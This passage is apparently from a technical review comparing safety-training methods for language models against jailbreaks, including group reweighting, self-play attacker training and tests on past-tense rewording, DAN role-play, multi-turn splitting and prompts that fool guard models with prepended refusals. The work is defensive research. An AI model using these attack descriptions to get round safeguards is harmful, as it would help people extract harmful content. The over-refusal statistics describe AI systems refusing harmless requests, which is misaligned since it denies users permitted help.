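Chen and colleagues' method, Vulnerability-Aware Alignment, applies group DRO to safety data, but to counter a different threat. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. This can undo the model's refusal training, especially if the data includes harmful examples, though even harmless data can do this.

Chen and colleagues first safety-trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 examples. They used their trial fine-tuning to divide these into vulnerable examples and the rest. They then acted as the customer and fine-tuned the model on about 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest from an ordinary task. Finally, they sent it 1,000 new harmful instructions and measured its harmful score, which is the share of answers that a moderation model flagged.

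During the safety training, the method samples more often from whichever group is doing worse. It also finds the small change to the model's parameters that raises the group's loss most, and trains the model to keep the loss low after that change. This perturbation imitates how later fine-tuning shifts the parameters, and its influence grows as training goes on.

Averaged over four customer tasks, the harmful score was 34.5% after ordinary safety training, 31.3% with the best of three rival defences, and 24.8% with Vulnerability-Aware Alignment. Vulnerability-Aware Alignment lowered the score by about 12 to 13 points when the customer's task was to classify film reviews or news articles, but by only 3.4 points when it was to follow general instructions. Accuracy on the customers' tasks barely changed, but it isn't a good test of over-refusal, because a model has little reason to refuse to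 classify a film review.

Chen and colleagues used the film-review task to test which parts of the method mattered.

| Safety training | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Full method | 20.0% |
| Full method, 10% of examples in the wrong group | 21.1% |
| No groups | 26.4% |
| Fixed importance sampling | 28.6% |
| Vulnerable group only | 29.3% |
| Other group only | 34.0% |

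About half of the improvement remained when training used no groups, so the parameter perturbation probably accounts for a good part of it. The rest depended on the groups and how training used them. Fixed importance sampling, which favours the smaller group by a set amount, did worse than ignoring the groups.

This seems to conflict with Sagawa and colleagues' results on image tasks, where equal sampling gave most of the benefit of group DRO. But the fixed rule in this test may not have been equal sampling. Chen and colleagues describe it as setting each group's sampling probability to the inverse of its frequency. Taken literally, with two groups, that rule would sample a group that makes up 20% of the data 80% of the time. Sampling both groups equally would be a better baseline.

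The groups seem fairly robust. Putting a tenth of the examples in the wrong group worsened the result by only about a point. Groups from the Llama model also worked for a Qwen model, where the harmful score after the longest customer fine-tuning fell from 33.1% to 22.1%. A developer might therefore need to run the trial fine-tuning only once for several models.

No variant in the table uses the groups without the perturbation, so the contribution of group DRO alone is unknown. The test instructions were also plain harmful requests. A jailbreak disguises the request without changing the parameters, so a model that still refuses plain requests after fine-tuning could fail against a jailbreak.

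In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) support the idea that perturbing the parameters adds something reweighting cannot. They found that changes to fewer than 0.5% of a model's neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case increase in its safety-training loss. Their method trains the model to withstand changes to the 1% of neurons most closely tied to safety. They report further gains from combining it with distributionally robust training on the data, but their data-side methods deal mainly with mislabelled preferences and shifts in the data, not groups of jailbreaks.

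### Training on the hardest jailbreaks

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) ran the closest test of upweighting hard examples without an attacker. They took 5,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and had a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters answer each one 64 times. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was harmful, and the share of harmful answers became the prompt's difficulty score.

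The model never gave a harmful answer to 2,607 of the prompts and gave only harmful answers to five others. Gupta and colleagues dropped both sets because they wanted prompts on which the model sometimes failed but had also given a safe answer to learn from. They trained one model on the hardest half of the remaining 2,388 prompts and another on a random half. If a prompt was in both halves, both models learned from the same safe answer.

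This is the simplest form of hard-example upweighting, in which half of the prompts get full weight and the rest get none. It resembles CVaR with α at 50%, except that the selection is fixed and depends on judged failures instead of the loss. In further runs, Gupta and colleagues mixed in an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, each paired with a helpful answer.

| Training data | ASR on WildJailbreak | Refusals of harmless look-alikes |
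|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% |
| Random half and harmless look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% |
| Hardest half and harmless look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% |

With the harmless prompts mixed in, choosing the hardest half lowered the attack success rate by 2.8 points but raised over-refusal by 19 points. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same tradeoff. Choosing the hardest half instead of a random half lowered its attack success rate from 6.8% to 3.4% but raised the share of harmless look-alikes it refused from 52.4% to 66.2%.

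Training on hard examples may simply make a model more cautious. To check this, suppose a developer chose at random between the two random-half models for each request. Using the more cautious one 39% of the time would match the hardest-half model's 49.0% refusal rate and give an attack success rate of 6.0%. The hardest-half model's actual attack success rate was 5.1%. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 4.7%, compared with an actual rate of 3.4%. The hardest prompts may therefore teach the model something beyond caution, but the advantage is small and would need repeated runs to confirm.

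The experiment may understate the value of choosing prompts by difficulty, because even the random half came from prompts that the model had sometimes failed on. A comparison with a random sample of all 5,000 prompts might show a larger difference. However, the experiment gave no weight to the five prompts that always worked, when a worst-case method should give them the most. Handwritten refusals would have solved that problem.

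Adding harmless look-alikes affected over-refusal much more than the choice of jailbreaks did. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it cut refusals of harmless look-alikes by 49 points with the random half of the jailbreaks and by 35 points with the hardest half.

The training prompts came from red teaming, although no attacker took part in the training itself. WildJailbreak consists of requests rewritten with tactics that its developers collected from real jailbreaks. The main test used held-out prompts from the same collection, and the other two safety tests were also fixed sets of prompts. The results therefore don't show how either model would do against an attacker who adapts to it.

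### Weights inside a single answer

Refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Some safety methods could help with this by assigning weights to parts of an answer instead of to requests, but they don't direct more training to a neglected language or type of jailbreak.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, trained models to refuse even when the start of a harmful answer was already in place. They also trained the models to make harmful answers less probable. One version gave every token of a refusal the same weight. The other gave more weight to tokens that matter for refusing, such as "cannot", using the formula

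weight = (P in a safety-trained model / P in the starting model)^(1/τ),

where P is the probability of the token and τ is a temperature, which they set at 5. If the safety-trained model gives "cannot" a probability of 60% and the starting model gives it 10%, the weight is 6^(1/5), or about 1.4. A token that the safety-trained model considers half as likely as the starting model does gets a weight of about 0.9.

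| ASR by type of attack | Llama 3, equal weights | Llama 3, token weights | Gemma 2, equal weights | Gemma 2, token weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening already in place | 5.5% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| GCG | 9.3% | 9.3% | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| AutoDAN | 9.5% | 8.8% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Long conversation | 48.9% | 44.7% | 52.5% | 34.7% |

The weights helped most against long conversations on Gemma and made almost no difference against GCG. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the weighting makes a model more likely to refuse after a longer stretch of harmful text, which would explain the gains in conversations. Refusals on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, rose from 40.7% to 44.0%. The published table gives the same two rates for both models, so it may contain a copying error.

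These weights depend on what another model has learned about refusing, not on where the model in training does badly, so they don't follow a worst-case rule. If that other model never learned to refuse translated requests, its token weights would be a poor guide for those requests.

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, by computing one loss for the reasoning and another for the final response, then adding them with separate weights. A developer can use this to correct a model that reasons safely but answers harmfully, or the reverse. The formula doesn't give extra weight to the requests that the model handles worst.

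*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) adds a worst-case rule to training that already rewards individual tokens according to human preferences. The method splits each answer into at most eight spans, cutting where the model's next-token prediction was uncertain. It then gives more weight to spans with a high loss, using KL weighting or a related divergence.

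Jin and colleagues tested this on mathematics and programming only. Accuracy rose by 4.4 points on a set of competition-style mathematics problems and by up to 2.7 points on a programming test, with 16% to 17% more training time. The programming result is weak evidence that the weights help, because ordinary supervised fine-tuning reached the same score. On another programming test, the KL version scored 2.4 points lower than unweighted training. Jin and colleagues say their method is meant for natural changes in wording, format or language, not for adversarial prompts. They showed that worst-case weighting of this kind is practical in language-model training, but did not measure its effect on refusals.

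They also cite group-robust preference optimization, which improves results for the worst-off group when group labels are available. The groups here are people with different opinions, so the work is useful evidence about fitting conflicting preferences. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, which are disguised requests rather than minority opinions about what the answer should be.

### The missing test of group DRO

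No published study appears to have trained a model on refusal data with group DRO and no attacker, then tested it on jailbreaks. The experiment wouldn't take much work or computing time, because the labels often exist already and group DRO adds little training time. It would need the equal-sampling baseline, the group of harmless look-alikes, and some jailbreaks from outside the training groups.

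Wu and colleagues came close to this design. They grouped each request with its disguised versions and trained without an attacker, but they gave no extra weight to the worst group. Instead, they penalized the model separately for treating versions of a request differently and for failing to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

On the Qwen model, these penalties brought over-refusal far below its level after plain fine-tuning on the same groups, but the model also refused fewer reworded harmful requests (46.7%, down from 63.6%). Over-refusal was 17.4% with both penalties, 74.5% with only the first and 48.7% with only the second, so both were needed. Group labels can therefore be useful for more than reweighting, although here the drop in unnecessary refusals came with some loss of safety.

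The same training reduced the success rate of GCG attacks optimized against each model from 47.1% to 21.8%, averaged over three models. Wu and colleagues hadn't trained the models against GCG, so training on a fixed set of disguises can give some protection against an attacker who searches for a prompt that works. It doesn't follow that changing the weights on those disguises would increase that protection.

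Some safety data sets also leave important groups empty. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found an example in the training data for guard models, which are classifiers that screen a chatbot's prompts and answers. A guard should recognize when an answer begins with a refusal but goes on to give harmful instructions. In WildGuardMix, a widely used data set, 10,651 answers to harmful prompts contain a refusal, and all are labeled "unharmful".

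WildGuard, a guard trained on these data, learned to associate refusal phrases with unharmful answers. Feng and colleagues added one of three refusal sentences to the start of otherwise unchanged harmful answers. For 37.7% of the answers, at least one of these sentences changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. Three control sentences without a refusal did so for only 0.7%. This could also affect the results of Gupta and colleagues, who used WildGuard as one of their three judges. If training made a model more likely to apologize before complying, WildGuard could score it as safer than it was.

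The setup resembles the Waterbirds task, with refusal phrases in place of backgrounds, so group DRO would be a natural remedy. But WildGuardMix has no harmful answers that contain refusals, so group DRO would have no examples of that group to upweight. A second data set, GR-Train, has 114 such answers among 43,074 examples, about twice the number of waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. Group DRO might work there, but Feng and colleagues instead suppressed a small number of the guards' internal components.

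Two guards trained on data from a third collection, Aegis2, were fooled much less often, at rates of 5.6% and 4.9%. Aegis2's developers had added 5,200 synthetic safe answers that went beyond direct refusals, for example by explaining a danger or offering other help. These answers weaken the link between safe answers and refusal phrases, but they don't fill the empty group. They may not explain the whole difference in rates, because the guards differ in other ways too.

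## Experiments that change the attacker

Measuring what an attacker adds requires training the same model with and without one and changing nothing else. In the closest published test, Liu and colleagues compared their self-play method, Self-RedTeam, with the same kind of training on a fixed set of prompts.

### Fixed prompts against self-play

Both versions used reinforcement learning and the same pool of seed prompts. In the static version, the model answered the prompts as written. In the self-play version, the model acted as attacker and rewrote half of the prompts before answering them.

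Liu and colleagues tested the models on disguised requests from WildJailbreak and on 1,500 ready-made HarmBench attacks, most of them aimed at other models. They also used DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a set of human-written jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character with no rules. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 51.4% of the time after static training and 27.2% after self-play. HarmBench attacks succeeded 8.3% of the time after static training and 4.6% after self-play.

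Training on safety rewards alone made the models worse at conversation, so a second pair of versions was also fine-tuned on 30,000 prompts, half of them from a general chat collection, with answers written by the starting model. In this pair, the gap on WildJailbreak narrowed to 50.5% against 37.2%, and the gap on DAN almost disappeared, at 10.4% for static training and 10.6% for self-play.

The next table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak for all five models in the study. The last is a Llama model that other developers had modified not to refuse.

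| Model | Static | Self-play | Static, with fine-tuning | Self-play, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion | 68.1% | 51.0% | 65.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 59.4% | 31.8% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 51.4% | 27.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 34.5% | 14.0% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
| Llama, modified | 69.5% | 53.6% | 43.2% | 24.0% |

Self-play did better in every row, with and without the fine-tuning. On the Qwen models, the fine-tuning narrowed the gap mainly by making the self-play defender 3 to 17 points less robust, while the static defender barely changed. The added examples probably pulled the model back toward its original answers, and the self-play defender had moved further from them.

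The results on DAN were less favourable to self-play. With fine-tuning, the two versions were within a point of each other on four of the five models. Without it, self-play did worse than static training on the standard Llama model, at 24.6% against 19.7%. One likely reason is that DAN prompts look quite different from what the attacker produces in training. The WildJailbreak test is more similar because it consists of rewritten requests from the same collection as the training prompts.

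Some of the smaller gaps may also be due to chance. For the modified Llama model, the 24.0% in the table is an average over eight checkpoints with a spread of ±8.1 points. Given that spread, a gap of 19 points looks real, but the 4.5-point gap on the standard Llama model could easily come from differences between runs.

### A near-perfect score in training

During training, the static defender looked better than the self-play defender. It soon gave almost no harmful answers to its own training prompts, and it more often chose correctly between refusing and answering. Reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward, so once nearly every answer earns full reward, the model has little left to learn. Self-play delays this point because the attacker keeps finding prompts on which the defender fails.

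The static defender's poor results on WildJailbreak also have a simpler explanation. It seems to have trained on no disguised requests, while the self-play defender trained on new ones at every step. Liu and colleagues call the static defender's training prompts static attacks, but they describe the whole pool as plain requests, and they kept WildJailbreak's disguised prompts for testing.

The comparison therefore shows that training on disguised requests helps against disguised requests, but it can't show how much of the benefit depends on a live attacker. A better control would be to train a fresh model on a fixed set of all the prompts the attacker wrote in one self-play run. If that model did as well as the self-play defender, the live attacker would matter only as a source of data.

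The static version also gave every prompt the same weight, so the study doesn't show that reweighted static data would do worse than self-play. Reweighting this pool would probably have achieved little, because the defender already did well on nearly all of it, leaving no neglected group to upweight, and no weighting could have added the missing disguises. A fair test would train with group DRO on the disguised prompts in WildJailbreak's training set, grouped by tactic, and test on attacks from other collections.

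The defenders in the two versions probably answered about the same number of prompts during training, even though self-play produced 50% more training samples. In self-play, half of the prompts passed through the attacker, and each of those gave one sample for the attacker and one for the defender, which accounts for the extra 50%.

### What self-play costs

With the extra training time of 44% to 48%, the standard Llama model took 2 hours 43 minutes to train on four GPUs instead of 1 hour 51 minutes, or about 11 GPU-hours instead of 7. With the auxiliary fine-tuning, the method added 15% to the training time of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and nothing to that of the Llama model. Training time at this scale is therefore a weak argument for replacing the attacker.

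The increase in over-refusal after self-play depends on the model. Without fine-tuning, the standard Llama model answered 95.2% of disguised but harmless requests after static training and 85.2% after self-play. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 98.5% and 94.0%. Fine-tuning reduced the difference to about one percentage point on these two models, but it was still almost nine points on the modified Llama model (89.4% against 80.6%).

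Extra caution doesn't seem to explain most of the gain in safety. If the static Llama defender had refused about a tenth of all requests at random, enough to lower its compliance with harmless requests to 85.2%, its attack success rate on WildJailbreak would have fallen from 34.5% to about 31%. With self-play, the rate was 14.0%. This calculation doesn't entirely rule out caution, because a model that refused anything that looked like a disguised harmful request could block more attacks than one that refused at random.

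To measure conversation quality, Liu and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares the answers with those of a stronger model. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model won 33.4% of these comparisons before training, 22.9% after static training and 20.7% after self-play. Since both versions lost so much, most of the damage came from the safety rewards, not the attacker. Fine-tuning raised the scores to 35.6% for the static version and 34.9% for the self-play version. A developer who cares about conversation would probably want the fine-tuned versions, which also have the smallest safety gap between them.

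Removing the private reasoning step may be a simpler way to keep conversation quality. Without it, self-play on the same Qwen model kept a conversation score of 31.7% and had an attack success rate of 37.3% on WildJailbreak, compared with 48.9% for the fine-tuned version. On the standard Llama model, removing the step cut the attack success rate to 2.4% but also cut compliance with disguised harmless requests to 52.8%.

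### What a fixed target does to an attacker

When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks late in training relied mainly on embedding the request in a detailed story or setting. The figure comes from 248 attacks, which GPT-4o classified by their most prominent tactic from a list of 35 known jailbreak tactics.

The variety of attacks can be expressed as an effective number of tactics, 2^H, where the entropy H is

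H = −(sum over tactics of *p* × log₂ *p*)

and *p* is the share of attacks that use a tactic. If the attacks were spread evenly over eight tactics, H would be 3 and the effective number would be 8. The attacker with the fixed target had an entropy of 0.90, or 1.9 effective tactics. The self-play attacker had 2.20, or 4.6.

When the target was fixed, only about half of the attacker's rewritten prompts kept the harmful or harmless character of the original. A static data set built with such an attacker would contain thousands of variations on one idea. Reweighting could help a little by giving more weight to the few attacks that used another tactic. In this sample, the next most common tactic, merely implying the harm, accounted for about ten attacks.

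The self-play attacker was more varied but still fairly narrow. Five of the 35 tactics made up 99% of its attacks, and its prompts were only about 4% more diverse in meaning than the untrained model's. Most of the difference between the two attackers therefore comes from how much variety the attacker with a fixed target lost.

Other teams found, as Tava did, that a changing defender doesn't always keep attacks varied. In preliminary runs for *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's automated red-teaming model, self-play against a single defender often ended with a narrow class of attacks. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender in alternation, and their attacker also settled on a few ways of framing its requests. They tried two techniques that keep token choices more random. One made the attacks slightly more varied but was hard to tune, and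 the other left the dominant strategy in place. They suggest rewarding the attacker for new strategies instead.

Training an attacker against several targets may matter as much as training it against one that changes during training. In one *GPT-Red* experiment, an attacker trained against nine frozen defenders. It learned to adapt its attacks to each defender, and attacks that worked on one often failed on others. A developer could apply the same idea to static data by collecting attacks against many models.

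The self-play method in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* favours rare cases as well as difficult ones when it replays stored training rounds, so the model trains on uncommon attacks more often than it would if the rounds were chosen at random.

### Other studies with a fixed-data control

In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison, though on a guard model that screens prompts. Their attacker draws on a growing pool of disguise strategies. For the static control, they generated a fixed training set with the final version of this attacker, which had 200 strategies. The other versions generated attacks during training, with the same budget and number of samples.

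| Attacks used in training | Harmful prompts flagged, average of nine tests |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen3Guard, the starting model) | 84.7% |
| Fixed set from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| Live attacker with 100 fixed strategies | 90.3% |
| Live attacker with 200 fixed strategies | 92.5% |
| Live attacker with a growing pool, no feedback from the guard | 91.7% |
| Live attacker with a growing pool and feedback | 95.0% |

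Unlike the static defender in the Self-RedTeam study, this control trained on disguised prompts, and it achieved almost half of the total improvement. Generating attacks from the same 200 strategies against the current guard added 2.9 points, and letting the strategies evolve with the guard's feedback added another 2.5. A live attacker therefore helped in this study too, but its benefit over good static attacks was much smaller than one would expect from the gaps on WildJailbreak.

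These figures can be compared fairly only at matching rates of false alarms, where the guard blocks harmless prompts. When Qi and colleagues stopped disguising the harmless prompts in the training data, the guard caught more harmful prompts, but the share of harmless prompts it let through on one test fell from 80.0% to 59.0%. The static control also used ordinary example weighting, so training it with group DRO over the 200 strategies might have narrowed the gap.

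A controlled experiment in *GPT-Red* points in the same direction. It trained a smaller GPT-5 model to resist prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a developer's instructions. The model faced either an attacker that learned alongside it or one of two frozen attackers, one of which could test drafts on the model before submitting them. Training against the learning attacker improved robustness fastest and gave the best final result on held-out tests. Frozen attackers can also write new prompts, though, so the experiment shows the benefit of letting the attacker learn but doesn't compare new attacks with a fixed set.

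### How much the choice of attacker matters

Several recent studies compare attackers with one another and have no static control. One is *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), which trains separate models for the two roles, as Paulus and colleagues do. Liu and colleagues found some interference between the roles on Llama, where the shared model refused 25.3% of the requests to write an attack. On the Qwen models the rate was about 0.1% or lower, so this drawback of sharing a model seems to depend on the starting model.

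Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender against either a 7- or a 14-billion-parameter attacker. Training against the larger attacker lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 31.7% to 21.2%. Compliance with disguised harmless requests also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%, so part of the gain may be due to greater caution. On DAN, the attack success rate fell only from 25.7% to 24.0%, which they think may reflect the narrow range of attacks in training.

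The attacker's starting skill also seems to matter. When Bullwinkel and colleagues skipped the attacker's preliminary training, the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1% over three runs. Refusing a weak attack is easier than generating a strong one, so an untrained attacker loses too often for the defender to learn much. But the standard deviation between runs without the preliminary training was 16.9 points, so this difference is uncertain, as are most conclusions from single runs in this field.

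Results for the same method also differ between teams. Bullwinkel and colleagues repeat figures from Paulus and colleagues for Self-RedTeam on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The attack success rate on DAN was 36.6%, barely below the untrained model's 39.3%. Liu and colleagues started from almost the same rate, 39.0%, and report 5.8% after self-play, or 22.2% with fine-tuning. The rates on WildJailbreak are much closer, at 41.1% from Paulus and colleagues and 31.8%, or 48.9% with fine-tuning, from Liu and colleagues. The difference on DAN, whatever its cause, is larger than most of the gaps between static training and self-play.

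### Attacks on activations and a rival without an attacker

Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with latent adversarial training and with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers need no attacker because they use a fixed data set to train a model's internal state to be disrupted when it begins to produce harmful content. The table gives the results for the standard Llama model.

| Measure | No extra training | Self-play, with fine-tuning | Latent adversarial training | Circuit breakers |
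|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, WildJailbreak | 67.5% | 19.2% | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| ASR, DAN | 54.0% | 21.3% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| ASR, HarmBench attacks | 25.9% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 10.5% |
| Disguised harmless requests answered | 98.4% | 90.8% | 82.4% | 89.2% |
| Alarming but harmless questions answered | 92.4% | 94.8% | 0.4% | 93.6% |
| Conversation score | 24.7% | 22.0% | 9.7% | 25.7% |

Latent adversarial training had the lowest attack success rates, but it also caused severe over-refusal. The over-refusal was less severe in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but even that model answered only 55.2% of the harmless questions that sound alarming, compared with 96.4% after self-play with fine-tuning. The low attack success rates are therefore poor evidence that attacking activations works better than attacking with words.

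The circuit-breaker results pose a stronger challenge to self-play. Liu and colleagues describe them as modest improvements, but on Llama the method beat fine-tuned self-play on DAN and on the HarmBench attacks, with similar compliance and better conversation. It did clearly worse on WildJailbreak, and on the Qwen model it had almost no effect on the attacks. Self-play has the practical advantage that it worked on both models without any change to its settings. Still, the Llama result shows that a method without an attacker can sometimes match one with an attacker, if it does more than reweight the examples.

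### Failures over several turns

Self-RedTeam trains on single prompts, and its defenders remain easy to defeat over several turns. Liu and colleagues tested them with X-Teaming, a method that splits a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and adapts them as the conversation goes on. They used 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, with ten attack plans per request and up to three turns per plan. The attacks succeeded 62% to 80% of the time on the Qwen models.

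If one success in ten plans was enough to count a request as answered, and the plans were independent, these rates would imply that each plan had only about a 9% to 15% chance of success. The defenders would then resist most single attempts, but users who could keep trying would still often succeed. Reweighting single prompts would not solve this problem either. Both kinds of training would need conversations to learn from, and an attacker that can hold a conversation is one way to produce them.

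## Tests on attacks that training left out

A model can do well on every kind of input in its training and still fail on a simple variation. Researchers look for such failures by disguising harmful requests in ways that did not appear in the model's training data or its attacker's prompts.

### A change of tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used a language model to reword 100 harmful requests from ten harm categories as questions about the past. They made up to 20 attempts per request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt drew a harmful answer.

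On GPT-4o, the attack success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% with 20 attempts at rewording each request. The extra attempts explain part of the rise, but a single rewording worked on 57% of the requests. If each attempt had a 57% chance of working on any request, 20 attempts would have succeeded on practically all of them, so rewording must have failed fairly consistently on some requests.

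The models are old by now, so their exact rates matter less than how each kind of training held up.

| Model | Direct, GPT-4 as judge | Past tense, GPT-4 as judge | Past tense, Llama 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0% | 27% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% |

R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues trained against an attacker that adds strings to a request, did worst according to one judge and slightly better than GPT-4o according to the other. The study gives no figure for the model R2D2 started from, so this training may have helped a little, but it clearly didn't solve the problem. Llama 3's lower rate may be partly due to a safety instruction that Andriushchenko and Flammarion placed before each request.

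The past-tense attack worked almost every time on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm. It worked less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, probably because those requests contained words that made them easy to recognize as harmful. Grouping the training data by harm category would not have revealed the weakness. GPT-4o refused nearly all the direct requests, so no category is likely to have had a high loss, and group DRO would have had little to upweight. A developer would have needed a group for past-tense requests, and few people had a reason to label requests by tense before this result.

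The gap was easy to fix once it was known. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 requests, each paired with the same short refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. They also added ordinary conversations to the training data and varied the number of them.

| Past-tense refusals as a share of the data | ASR, past tense | Refusals of borderline harmless requests |
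|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

This is close to a reweighting experiment. The 394 refusals stay the same while the ordinary conversations fall from about 19,300 to about 900, so each refusal has more relative weight. Raising the refusals' share from 2% to 5% completed the repair but more than tripled over-refusal. Treating harmless questions about history as a separate group might have limited that increase.

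The repair is also narrower than it looks from the zeros. One model wrote both the training and test rewordings from the same instructions, so the result shows only that refusals carry over to new requests reworded in the same way. They may not carry over to other kinds of rewording. Future-tense rewordings, for example, had worked on 25% of requests before the fine-tuning, and the study reports no test of them afterwards.

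### Why averages hide a gap

R2D2 looks much more robust when success rates are averaged over several attacks than when we count the requests on which at least one attack works. *MixAT* tested it on 40 requests with seven types of attack. GCG, the attack used in its training, never succeeded, but persuasive paraphrases worked on 65% of requests and human-written jailbreaks on 45%. The average success rate over all seven was 21%, but at least one attack worked on 77.5% of requests.

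Let *s*(*i*, *a*) be 1 if attack *a* gets a harmful answer to request *i*, and 0 otherwise. There are then three ways to combine the results:

- average rate = mean over *a* and *i* of *s*(*i*, *a*)
- worst-attack rate = max over *a* of [ mean over *i* of *s*(*i*, *a*) ]
- any-attack rate = mean over *i* of [ max over *a* of *s*(*i*, *a*) ]

The any-attack rate is never below the worst-attack rate, which is never below the average rate. If five attacks each succeed on 20% of requests, the average and worst-attack rates are both 20%. The any-attack rate is also 20% if all five succeed on the same requests, but 100% if each succeeds on a different fifth of them.

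The worst-attack rate has the same form as the group DRO objective, with one group for each attack. The any-attack rate has the same form as the objective for training with an attacker, because it takes the maximum over attacks for each request before averaging over requests. The any-attack rate is the better measure of coverage, since a person who wants an answer to one request can try every attack and needs only one to work.

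The next table uses *MixAT*'s results for versions of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Average rate | Worst-attack rate | Any-attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 21.1% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| CAT, retrained | 17.1% | 55.0% | 67.5% |
| Paraphrases only | 22.1% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| MixAT | 2.5% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| MixAT with GCG strings | 2.1% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The model trained only on paraphrases resisted nearly all paraphrases but failed on 55% of requests under GCG. R2D2 resisted GCG but was vulnerable to paraphrases, and the two models had the same any-attack rate.

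An any-attack rate can only rise as testers add attacks or tries, so rates from different sets of attacks aren't comparable. The judge's errors also accumulate. If a judge wrongly flags one refusal in a thousand, a request that gets 1,000 refusals has a 63% chance of being counted as a successful attack.

### Prompts that work back from the answer

MixAT's low attack success rates did not hold under a new attack. In Distributional Adversarial Training, Hu and colleagues combined a continuous attack with 1,600 prompts that a diffusion model generated from harmful answers.

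They tested the models on 100 behaviours from another collection, JailbreakBench, with five attacks: GCG, an attacker model that revises its prompts, 1,000 random changes to spelling and capital letters, 1,000 repeats of the plain request, and about 1,000 prompts from the diffusion model. The table shows the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It leaves out the column for plain repeats, but its average includes them.

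| Training | GCG | Attacker model | Random spelling | Diffusion prompts | Average of five | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 59.8% | 100% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 34.6% | 94% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 21.0% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 23.8% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG strings | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 17.4% | 77% |
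| Distributional Adversarial Training | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 10.0% | 36% |

Against the three older methods that train with an attacker, GCG succeeded on only 4% to 9% of behaviours, but diffusion prompts succeeded on 77% to 94%. The new method's average rate is only seven points lower than MixAT's, but its any-attack rate is 41 points lower. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the any-attack rate is 57 points lower (18% against 75%).

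False alarms by the judge probably don't explain the high rates. The judge flagged none of CAT's roughly 200,000 answers under random spelling or plain repeats. It could still make more mistakes on the varied answers that diffusion prompts produce.

The diffusion prompts are a bigger problem for the comparison, because Distributional Adversarial Training had trained on prompts from the same procedure and the older methods had not. The other four attacks give a fairer test. The rate at which at least one of them succeeds must lie between the highest single rate and the sum of all four. That range is 8% to 18% for the new method, 13% to 17% for CAT and 4% to 10% for MixAT. MixAT had trained on GCG strings, which gives it an advantage on one of the four attacks. Even allowing for that, the new method shows no clear lead on attacks outside its own training.

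The five attacks also include no past-tense or translated requests, although Hu and colleagues present models' failures on such requests as the reason for their method. Training on diffusion prompts may well help with both, since they are more varied than prompts disguised in only one way, but the published tests don't show whether it does.

### Separating the data from the attack

Hu and colleagues also trained a Llama model on the diffusion prompts without the continuous attack. With the earlier results, this gives four any-attack rates to compare.

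| | Without diffusion prompts | With diffusion prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No continuous attack | 100% | 88% |
| Continuous attack | 88% | 36% |

When trained with only the continuous attack, the model failed on 88% of behaviours under diffusion prompts. When trained with only the diffusion prompts, it failed on 23% under those prompts but on 88% under random spelling changes. Each kind of training therefore fixed a weakness that the other left almost unchanged. However, the top-left figure comes from the original chat model, so the comparison lacks a model that had ordinary refusal training on plain requests.

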